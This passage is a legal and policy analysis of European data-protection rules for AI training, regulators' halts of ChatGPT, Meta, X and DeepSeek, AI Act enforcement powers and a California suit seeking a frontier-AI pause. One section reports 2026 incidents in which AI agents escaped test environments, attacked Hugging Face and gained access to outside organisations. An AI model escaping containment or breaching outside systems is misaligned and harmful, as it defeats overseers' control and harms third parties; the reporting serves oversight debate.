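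The complaints also differ in legal weight. A company that collects personal data without specifying a purpose already violates the GDPR. Secrecy about data can be a breach or a legitimate way to protect trade secrets, and no law requires companies to lobby for unselfish reasons.

### Why an unspecified purpose is a legal problem

Under the purpose limitation rule, which also applies in the UK, a company's purposes for using personal data must be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and it may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with them. The British regulator, the ICO, explained in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that a company cannot assess its other duties until it has met this one. For example, a company may keep only the personal data it needs, and nobody can judge what it needs without knowing its purpose. The company also has to explain that purpose to the people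 whose data it uses and consider whether they would reasonably expect it.

The ICO divided AI development into stages with separate purposes, such as gathering text from the web, training a model on it, and building an application on the model. A company that does all three must document each purpose separately. If it later wants to train a second model on the same data, it must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. An important factor is what people reasonably expected when the company first used their data.

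The ICO published this analysis for consultation and did not accuse any particular developer of a breach. Its French counterpart, the CNIL, has been more concrete, listing purposes it considers too vague, such as "Development of a generative AI model" and "Development and improvement of an AI system". It even considers developing a model "to identify a person's age" too vague, because the developer has not said what type of model it is.

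The most authoritative European analysis is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The board brings together the EU's data-protection authorities and tries to make them apply the GDPR consistently. It adopted the opinion in December 2024, after Ireland's authority asked how the law applied to AI models and noted that national authorities had no common position.

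The board told authorities to expect "a certain degree of detail" about purpose, even when a developer does not yet know how people will use a model. The developer might describe the type of model, its expected functions and any context it already knows, such as whether the model is for research or for profit, and whether the company will sell it or keep it for internal use.

Internal use matters for the slowdown debate because a lab might never release a model that it uses to build successors. If that model's training data included personal data from Europe, a privacy regulator could ask what the model was for. The regulator could object to a vague answer but would have much less basis for objecting to a clear one, because data-protection law does not forbid building an AI that is better at AI research.

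### The legitimate interests test

A developer also needs a legal ground for using the data. Consent is rarely practical for text copied from the web, because the developer has no contact with most of the people who wrote it or appear in it. Most developers therefore rely on legitimate interests.

An interest is different from a purpose. It is the broader benefit that the company or someone else hopes to get, such as income from selling a chatbot, whereas the purpose is what the company will do with the data. The EDPB applied the test to AI models in three steps, and a developer has to pass all of them:

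1. **Interest.** The interest must be lawful, "clearly and precisely articulated", and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users may qualify, and so may detecting fraud.
2. **Necessity.** Using the data must actually serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. If a model trained without personal data would do the job, the developer fails. The amount of personal data also counts.
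3. **Balance.** People's interests and rights must not override the developer's interest. An authority considers how sensitive the data is, how the developer obtained it, what could happen to people as a result, and whether they could reasonably have expected this use.

A developer that would fail the balancing step can add safeguards, such as letting anyone opt out without giving a reason or replacing real names with invented ones. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

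Vagueness is most obviously a problem at the first step, but it also affects the balance. The board noted that a precisely defined interest makes the benefits and risks easier to see. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 case about Meta's use of data from across its services and other websites. The court accepted that "product improvement", an aim about as vague as "to develop and improve AI", could in principle be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights given such extensive and unexpected processing.

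National courts may be more lenient. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted that training AI was a legitimate aim and that Meta had done enough to reduce the effect on users, who could object. The judges decided the case in summary proceedings, so they did not examine the facts as fully as in an ordinary trial.

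### The same forum posts under two purposes

Suppose a company copies a million posts from an open internet forum. About 50,000 come from a board where people with diabetes exchange advice, and the rest are about football, recipes and broken cars. Most people use nicknames, but some posts contain enough detail for a neighbour to recognise the writer.

The company's privacy notice gives its purpose as "to develop and improve AI". This fails the purpose limitation rule, which is checked before the legitimate interests test, because it is almost identical to one of the French regulator's examples of a purpose that fails.

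If a regulator applied the test anyway, the company's interest might be lawful and real, but the company would not have stated it precisely. Necessity would be almost impossible to judge, because any post could improve some AI system. The company could justify taking everything, and nobody could say whether fewer posts would have been enough. The balance would be no easier to judge, because a regulator cannot weigh the benefits of an unknown product, and the people who wrote the posts may feel differently about a spelling checker than about a system that profiles them.

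Now suppose the company wants to use the same million posts to train a named medical assistant, which clinics will buy to answer patients' questions about diet and insulin. This purpose is specific. The French regulator, CNIL, would probably accept it for the training stage too, because its slides treat a clear and legitimate purpose for the finished system as covering its development (CNIL, 2024). The ICO would want the company to describe the training and the application separately.

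The assistant should also pass the interest step. But the company loses 95% of its data at the necessity step, because it does not need posts about football to explain insulin. To keep the other 50,000 posts, it would have to show why medical textbooks, invented conversations or posts without identifying details would not work as well. It might succeed, since patients often describe symptoms in ways that textbooks don't.

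The balance would then depend partly on the forum. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a consultation draft from July 2026, compares two platforms. One is open to everyone, allows scraping and warns its users about it, so they can reasonably expect developers to take their data. The other blocks automated copying and states that it does not allow AI training, so its users cannot reasonably expect scraping. If the forum resembles the first platform and the safeguards are good, the medical assistant has a fair chance of passing.

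Because these posts are about people's health, the company also needs a specific exception to the GDPR's ban on using health data. Passing the legitimate interests test is not enough. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public". For this exception, the Court of Justice asks whether the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the information available to the general public, so it is not enough that anyone can read the post. Someone who describes their own diabetes under their real name might meet that standard. Describing their mother's diabetes does not meet it, because the decision to make that information public is hers.

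A company with a broader purpose may have an advantage here. Drawing on a 2019 ruling about search engines, the EDPB's draft suggests that a developer might escape the full prohibition if it collects sensitive data only incidentally. The conditions are strict. The developer must try to filter out the sensitive data, delete what it finds and stop the model from revealing the rest. A company that wants the diabetes posts because they are about diabetes cannot claim that it collected them incidentally.

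The rules on informing people can have a similar effect. In one of the board's examples, a developer takes posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people. Contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, so a public notice may be enough. But a developer that adjusts a model with recent data from a closed group of 5,000 named people has to tell each of them.

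These differences are reasonable if the aim is to protect the people most exposed to harm. But they give a developer some reason to describe its plans broadly and collect data from everywhere. Regulators can discourage this by rejecting purposes that are too broad, and by insisting that a developer with no need for health data exclude the diabetes board. The draft already tells developers to exclude sites that by their nature are likely to contain sensitive data.

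### Whether a general-purpose model can have a specific purpose

Developers reply that they cannot list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, which summarises 46 responses to its consultation, reports that developers and some law firms argued that the "open-ended" uses of generative AI made it hard to be explicit about a model's purposes at the training stage. One language model can draft contracts, answer customers' emails and suggest ideas for a party. Some financial firms that use other companies' models added that fixing purposes during training could restrict what they did with the models later.

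Some civil society groups agreed that nobody could define a specific purpose when training such a model. If they are right, training these models on personal data would be unlawful, because the GDPR has no general exception for technologies too flexible to describe.

Regulators have avoided that conclusion by asking about a model's abilities instead of its uses. *AI system development*, from the French regulator CNIL, tells the makers of general-purpose systems to name the type of system, such as a large language model, and the functions that are technically feasible. It also encourages them to list the riskiest abilities they can foresee and any functions excluded by design. In 2025 the CNIL confirmed that it applied purpose limitation flexibly to such systems, according to the National Law Review. The ICO kept its position after the consultation and said it would consider giving examples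 of sufficiently specific purposes.

The company with the forum posts could therefore rewrite its notice to say that it is training a large language model to answer questions, summarise and translate text, and write code, that it will sell access to the public, and that it will not offer a tool for looking up private individuals. This would probably meet the French standard without listing any customer's use.

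It could pass the balancing test too. In one of the EDPB's draft examples, an organisation builds a text generator using only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public. It respects copyright, limits what the model can memorise and repeat, makes it easier for people to exercise their rights, and names its sources. The board thought the test "may generally be considered as met".

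These regulators are not asking developers for a complete list of uses, which developers rightly say is impossible. Hardly anyone else in authority has asked for one either.

The regulators' solution has its own weakness, because every frontier lab could publish the same accurate description of a large language model. That might satisfy the law, but the public would learn very little about why a particular company was building a particular model. Developers also cannot foresee every ability a model will have. GPT-2, for example, learned some French by accident.

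The draft guidelines may lower the standard further. When a company has not decided how people will use a general-purpose model, the board recommends that it state its objective, including whether this is commercial, public or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* points out that the board's 2024 opinion did not address this situation. "A commercial model for outside customers" would describe most products of most AI companies. But the recommendation is about the interest, and a developer would still have to specify its purpose under the separate rule. The board could also change the text after the consultation.

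### Proposals to write AI into the GDPR

EU lawmakers may change the GDPR's legitimate interest test. As part of its simplification of digital law, the Commission proposed a new article recognising the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have had to show that processing the data was necessary and pass a balancing test, and people would have had an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

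The EU's data-protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), did not think the article was needed, and pointed out in February that developers could already rely on legitimate interests in some cases. In June, *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), published by the regulation think tank CERRE, criticised the wording, objecting that the Commission had not defined the "operation" of AI, had left out the interests of third parties, and would let member states bring back a consent requirement.

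In April, national governments opposed the new article in a draft compromise, which Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented as final. But on 21 October they adopted a negotiating position that included a version of the article as Article 88bis, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

People disagree about what Article 88bis would do. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) reads it as confirming what many developers already do. The article refers to the existing legal ground of legitimate interests, which includes the balancing test. noyb, the campaign group led by Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, so that companies' profits would typically outweigh people's privacy.

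Cornelißen's reading seems more natural, because a reference to a legal ground normally brings its conditions with it. But noyb has reason to worry. If the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, companies will more easily pass the first step, and they will probably argue that lawmakers wanted the balance to favour them too. The right to object also looks weaker than in the Commission's proposal, because the governments refer to the existing right. Under that right, people must give reasons related to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

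For the company with the forum posts, the change might make "to develop and improve AI" more acceptable as an interest. It would not obviously make that aim a specified purpose, since purpose limitation is a separate rule. The change would do little for the medical assistant, since Cornelißen reports that the governments would allow sensitive data in training sets only when a company had collected it incidentally, and require the company to delete it where possible.

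None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate.

Some uses of data remain off limits no matter how clearly a company describes them. In December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' AI agents could read. The regulator understood this purpose and rejected it, and the companies agreed not to go ahead.

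### Why the complaint does not settle whether to pause

Officials responded to developers' unclear aims in three different ways, and each response also depended on something other than that complaint. The case for delay in Chung's article started from secrecy about data, though she stopped short of asking for a pause. European privacy regulators asked for more disclosure. Ferguson, speaking only for himself, distrusted the idea of letting companies coordinate.

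Supporting a pause because developers are secretive means assuming that a pause would lead to controls and that controls would be much harder to introduce later. The 2023 letter did not ensure that controls would follow. The second assumption has better support, since the EDPB still considered it difficult in 2026 to delete personal data from a trained model.

Privacy law contains a delay that fits the complaint better. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB suggested, as an extra safeguard, that developers wait a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. Anyone can understand what this delay is for and judge whether it has worked. But it applies to one dataset at a time, so a lab could train another model while it waited.

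Regulators who prefer disclosure have to assume that developers will tell the truth and that someone can act on the information. A regulator is more likely to be able to act on it than most individuals are. A person with diabetes is unlikely to read the privacy notice of an AI company they have never dealt with. The board admits that even people who know their data will be scraped may find it difficult to prevent.

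Ferguson assumes that companies with selfish motives would use an exemption to do more harm than good. This is plausible, because outsiders might struggle to supervise how companies used it. But a company's motives can't settle whether the danger is real. A restaurant owner who reports rats in a competitor's kitchen may be right even if he only wants the competitor's customers.

The complaint is not necessary to justify a pause either. A lab could publish its training data, purpose and board minutes and still build an agent that escapes and attacks other companies, and the argument for slowing down would be as strong as before. Unclear aims matter to that argument mainly because they make it harder for outsiders to judge how large the danger is and whether developers are handling it well.

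### What disclosure can answer

European lawmakers, and some of the companies themselves, have responded to the complaints mostly with disclosure. The measures answer different parts of them:

| Measure | What it helps to clarify | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice and legitimate interests assessment | The purpose of using personal data | Whether the company keeps to that purpose |
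| Summary of training data under the AI Act | The main sources of data | Smaller sources, and why the company wanted the data |
| Published safety framework | Methods for testing and controlling models | Whether the company follows the framework |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Actual safety practices and perhaps motives | The purpose of using personal data, unless evaluators may examine it |

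Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets and state whether they used licensed material or their own users' data. Larger companies also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A company that scraped two million domains would name 200,000 of them, so a small diabetes forum might not be listed.

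This answers a good part of the complaint about secrecy. The EDPB recommends going further, with a searchable list of domains and web addresses and the dates of collection. But readers could not learn from either list why the developer wanted the data, and a summary published with the finished model comes too late for anyone who wanted to keep their posts out of the training data.

Safety frameworks describe a company's methods, including the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it will adopt if a model has them. Anthropic published one in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish theirs. A framework can also provide some evidence about motives. If a company asks everyone to slow down when its own framework would let it continue, officials can ask what has changed. There may be a good answer, such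 as a recent incident. A company can rewrite its framework when a rule becomes inconvenient, but outsiders can compare the versions.

Outside evaluators could learn much more. Constantin reported that Amodei promised them desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk staff, and said they would be free to publish what they found. People with that access could notice if a company's internal reasons for slowing down differed from its public ones. But their job is to check safety, so they might spend a year at a lab without asking whether it had a legal ground for using forum posts. A privacy regulator could not treat their approval as proof that it had one.

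Greater disclosure may also expose information that companies have good reason to protect. Trade bodies told the ICO that stating a detailed purpose could reveal a future product to competitors. The ICO replied that a meaningful explanation does not have to include source code or proprietary algorithms. Companies can also show a regulator more than they publish. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which technology companies discuss AI products with the commission before launch. These discussions may clarify a company's purpose for the regulator without telling anyone else more about it.

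### Evidence that aims had become clear

A specified purpose is too broad if nobody can think of any personal data that it would stop the company from collecting, or any use of the data that it would rule out. The best evidence that a purpose is specific enough would be a record of the company rejecting or deleting data because it did not fit. A regulator could also give the wording to several people and ask which datasets it allows. If their answers differed widely, the company would need to make the wording more precise.

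A good test of disclosure is whether someone who posted on the diabetes board can find out if a developer took their posts. Independent auditors should also be able to confirm that a sample of the training data matches the published summary. Without such checks, even a long summary might be inaccurate.

Motives are harder to establish, because a company can have several at once and its executives may disagree. Internal documents would help, particularly if the reasons in them for a slowdown matched the company's public ones. The plaintiffs in *Buist* may eventually obtain some. It would also be informative if a company kept supporting a slowdown after losing its lead, when the same rules would protect a competitor.

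Until then, officials can look at what companies do when they get nothing in return. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals do is modest evidence of sincerity, because it exposes the company to criticism without protecting it from competition.

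## What regulators can legally stop, and what happened when they did

A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. A regulator with the right powers would not need the company's cooperation, but no regulator in the European Union or the United States clearly has the power to order a development pause. Data-protection authorities can forbid the use of personal data, and they have done so several times. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to keep a model off the European market, but by early December 2026 it had apparently not used that power.

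### What a privacy regulator can forbid

Article 58 of the GDPR allows a data-protection authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Training counts as processing when the training text contains personal data, so an authority could in principle order a developer to stop a training run. It could also order the developer to erase data, and the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion mentions erasing a model as a last resort. No European authority seems to have ordered a developer to erase a frontier model.

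The power depends on personal data, so a developer can escape a ban by removing the data and carrying on. Suppose an authority bars a lab from using Europeans' social media posts, which make up 5% of its training text. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that the part of a model's loss due to limited data shrinks roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.28}$, where $D$ is the amount of text. Without the posts, that part of the loss is multiplied by

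$$0.95^{-0.28}\approx 1.014$$

which is an increase of 1.4%. The lab could probably make up the difference with text from elsewhere. This estimate treats the posts as ordinary text, though. A model that lost most of its Finnish would get noticeably worse at Finnish, so the ban might affect European users more than it delayed the frontier.

The authority also needs jurisdiction. The GDPR covers companies that process data in connection with an establishment in the EU, and companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. When a company has a recognised main establishment in one member state, that country's authority takes the lead in cross-border cases. For OpenAI, Meta and X, the lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In an emergency, other authorities can still impose provisional measures for up to three months in their own territory.

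### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a provisional limitation on OpenAI's processing of the data of people in Italy, effective immediately. A bug that exposed ChatGPT users' data on 20 March prompted the order. Any national authority could take up the case because OpenAI had no recognised European establishment at the time. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and offering to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

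Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for lifting the halt. They concerned transparency, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for training on users' data, according to Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet most of them. It restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the halt order.

The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the halt with getting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. Its author believes OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily. This can't be proven, but ChatGPT had been available for four months without them, which supports the claim. OpenAI did not have to change its next model or retrain an existing one.

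The punishment came much later and did not last. Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Among other breaches, the authority found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began using personal data. Although this breach concerned training itself, the authority left the models in use.

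On 18 March 2026, the Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the judge considered only the first, on jurisdiction. The Garante had opened its formal case on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The judge held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, and did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

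Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can still pursue the case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take it over. *Establish, Then Escape?* questions whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If it cannot, a company could launch a product unlawfully, correct the problem and open an Irish office, and no authority could fine it for the launch. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that pending cases move to the new lead authority, which supports the law firm's reading. But she did not explain how Ireland would gain power over conduct that had already ended, so the objection has merit.

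The judgment is a bigger problem for fines than for halts. An authority orders a halt to stop something a company is still doing, which the lead authority clearly has power over. The judge also listed urgent provisional measures as an exception to Ireland's role as lead authority, so Italy could probably suspend a chatbot again in an emergency. It is unclear whether the Garante appealed.

### Meta and X in Ireland

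Ireland's Data Protection Commission stopped two companies from training on Europeans' posts without issuing a final order against either.

In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train its models on public content that adults in the EU had shared on Facebook and Instagram, after what the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary calls intensive engagement with the Irish regulator. During the pause, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for its opinion on AI models. Meta clarified its notices, improved its objection form, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. It resumed in late May 2025, more than 11 months after the pause began.

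According to the commentary, the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original plan. That seems to overstate the change, because Meta still used adults' public posts unless they objected, which was the part of the plan that campaigners disliked most. Britain's ICO had raised similar questions, and Meta announced after only three months that it would resume there.

The case against X moved faster. In August 2024 the Irish regulator applied urgently to the High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. It was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X gave an undertaking on 8 August and made it permanent in September, which ended the proceedings.

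Although the undertaking was permanent, it covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so it did not settle what the company could do with later ones. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, which suggests that the undertaking had not ended the practice.

Both companies agreed to stop, so no judge had to decide whether the regulator could have forced them to. The same is true of the companies that agreed in 2026 not to train on private messages that AI agents could read. Agreements are quicker than litigation and less likely to fail on a technicality the way the Italian fine did, but they leave the limits of the law unclear.

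### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was less cooperative. When its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, the Garante asked how it used Italians' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary.

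Italy's order against DeepSeek is the longest halt that any of these regulators imposed by order, and it changed the company's behaviour least. Italy could make the official service hard to obtain, but it had little influence over DeepSeek, which had no European office and was willing to leave. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers needed to run it, so people in Italy could run it on their own computers or use it through another company.

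South Korea had more success. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app, and the company stopped offering downloads there on 15 February 2025, though existing users could keep using the app. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. It revised its privacy policy for Korean users, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

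Other kinds of regulator can also block a chatbot. In January 2026, Malaysia's communications regulator restricted access to Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. The regulator restored access 12 days later, after X added safeguards.

| Halt | Legal route | What stopped | What the company changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, March 2023 | Provisional order under the GDPR | The service in Italy | Privacy notice, opt-out from training, age check | About 4 weeks |
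| Ireland and Meta, June 2024 | Agreement with the regulator | Training on EU adults' public posts | Clearer notices, easier objection, technical safeguards | Over 11 months |
| Ireland and X, August 2024 | Court application, then an undertaking | Training Grok on certain EU posts | Gave up using those posts | Permanent |
| Italy and DeepSeek, January 2025 | Order under the GDPR | Processing of data from people in Italy | Nothing significant | Still in force in March 2026 |
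| South Korea and DeepSeek, February 2025 | Recommendation that the company accepted | New downloads of the app | Privacy policy, transfers of prompts | About 10 weeks |
| Malaysia and Grok, January 2026 | Restriction by the communications regulator | Access in Malaysia | Safeguards on image generation | 12 days |

### Whether development slowed elsewhere

None of these halts stopped a company from training a more capable model, and there is little sign that they delayed one. Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, then its most capable model, in July 2024, less than six weeks after it paused in Europe. In October, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 specialised chips. xAI released Grok-2 five days after X gave its undertaking. DeepSeek published an improved version of its V3 model in March 2025, when South Koreans could not download its app.

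Zuckerberg's statement is stronger evidence than the releases. He was describing a large training run that went ahead during the European pause, whereas a lab may finish training a model weeks before releasing it.

The Italian halt of 2023 is a poor test of whether regulators can interrupt training. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so there was no obvious training run for the Garante to stop. He gave no sign that the Garante's order was the reason. Negotiations with regulators may have slightly delayed some models, but any such delay would be a side effect, and short compared with the six-month pause that the open letter's signatories wanted.

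The halts had a clearer effect on what Europeans could use. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU until March 2025, saying that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. Someone worried about privacy might accept that delay, but it had no benefit for someone worried about what the next model could do, because the model existed anyway.

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

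The European Commission can act because of what a model might do, even if nobody's personal data is involved. It alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, under Article 88 of the *EU AI Act*, so a national regulator that wants to act against such a model has to ask the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to go through these steps:

1. It demands documents and information from the provider.
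2. It evaluates the model, if necessary with independent experts.
3. It requests measures. Under European Commission's *Article 93*, these can include reducing a serious systemic risk, restricting the sale of the model, or withdrawing it from the market.
4. It fines the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The third step is a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined for that alone. In July, the European Commission set out detailed procedures for the second step in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, or for the same access as the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.

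The same regulation contains the nearest thing to an emergency stop. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, such as preventing a model from reaching the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law.

The Commission can influence companies more by restricting market access than by fining them. For a company with €40 billion in annual sales, a quarter of them in the EU, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion, while a year's exclusion would put €10 billion of sales at risk. But the company could still accept the loss and go on training, or keep the new model for internal use.

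The Commission's lawyers would have some basis for arguing that it can order training to stop. Keeping a model off the market is only one example of an interim measure, and Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for risks to be reduced without specifying how. If an evaluation showed that a partly trained model was already dangerous, stopping the run might be the obvious way to reduce the risk.

The company would have a good reply, because an implementing regulation can set out procedures for the powers in the AI Act but cannot add new ones, and the Act does not mention a power to halt training. The Act also largely excludes research and testing done before a model is on sale, and this exclusion became the main subject of legal dispute in late 2026.

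### Agents that escaped during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. Constantin (2026) reported in mid-October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that the office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

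Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Dublin that the office was asking about security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission had also held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss recursive self-improvement and models escaping control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Some of the experts worried that many incidents were going unreported.

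That day Virkkunen also said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This was optimistic, because the attacks happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

The doubt comes from Article 2(8), which excludes any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry thought the exclusion very clearly applied. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews interviews, quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had entered service by escaping. He added that the law's drafters never had such escapes in mind.

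An anonymous Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison shows why an authority should be able to act, but it gives little support for reading the Act that way. A model enters the market when somebody supplies it, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. Biosafety rules also apply inside a virus laboratory, whereas the AI Act does not seem to apply inside an AI laboratory.

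The Commission has better arguments than this one:

- Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of those models, as well as from their sale or use. That would mean little if development were entirely exempt.
- The exclusion covers only the period before a model goes on the market. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, it could not rely on it.
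- The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This helps less than it seems to, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody planned these escapes.

The first argument is the most promising. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already have these duties for models they sell in Europe, so the Commission can say it is judging how a provider manages risk rather than regulating a particular experiment. The argument is much weaker against a lab that has never sold a model in Europe.

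According to the same report, the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, it will not gain the power to pause development. The official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this reading, the AI Office can act only after an agent has escaped and caused trouble in Europe.

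Regulators also need staff to enforce the rules. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the office's employees worked on AI safety. That may be enough to investigate two companies, but checking every large training run for escape risks would probably take more people.

American regulators do not face the same exemption. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarised. The FTC can ask a federal court to stop a company that is breaking consumer law or is about to. To get a court order against a training run, it would have to persuade a judge that the run was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury. The FTC has not said that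 it intends to seek such an order.

### The California suit for a halt

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Four of the five are also defendants in *Buist*, where subscribers allege that the companies agreed to go too slowly.

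The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The main statute lets a judge forbid a practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that harms its mission.

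The harder part is persuading a judge that building frontier models is unfair in the legal sense. The companies' warnings are good evidence that they knew of a danger, though some of the same executives also say that stopping would be worse. The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered the danger in 2025 and chose to require safety frameworks and incident reports instead of a ban. A judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced and what would end the halt, which the 2023 letter left open. So the nonprofits seem unlikely to get everything they want, but they might get a narrower order, such as one against running certain tests on computers with internet access.

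The suit still matters for regulators because a win for the nonprofits would show that a public enforcer could also seek a development pause, at least for companies within the court's reach. California's attorney general can sue under the same statute without having lost any money. Several of the defendants have their headquarters in California, and an order against a company could apply to its work wherever its computers are, while a European halt covers only one territory. Chinese labs would probably be outside the court's reach.

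### The rulings that would settle the question

The most useful ruling would be one from the EU's Court of Justice on whether the duty to reduce risks from a model's development applies before that model is on the market. The court could get the question if the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's escapes and the company appealed. If the judges sided with the company, the Commission would have to wait until a model was on the market to enforce the duty, or ask lawmakers to change the exemption.

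Even if the Commission won, the judges could uphold a fine for poor risk assessment without deciding whether officials may stop a training run. They would rule on that only if the Commission ordered a company to suspend a run and the company challenged the order. Such a case is unlikely soon, because the Commission says it will not take enforcement action during the testing phase.

The Court of Justice could decide whether a new Irish office takes older privacy cases away from other authorities, as critics of the Rome judgment suggest. A ruling would clarify who can punish a company for a past launch. It would not let any privacy regulator limit a model's capability, because a developer that used no personal data would still be outside the GDPR.

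## Whether supervising individual companies can replace a pause

Rulings on those powers may be years away, and regulators rarely use the powers they clearly have. Most of their work with AI companies is supervision. Officials read a company's plans, tell it what they think breaks the law, and check whether it makes changes. Regulators who say that existing law is enough mostly rely on supervision. In the autumn of 2026, the Irish and British data-protection authorities each published an account of what their supervision had achieved.

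### Ireland's record from 2021 to 2025

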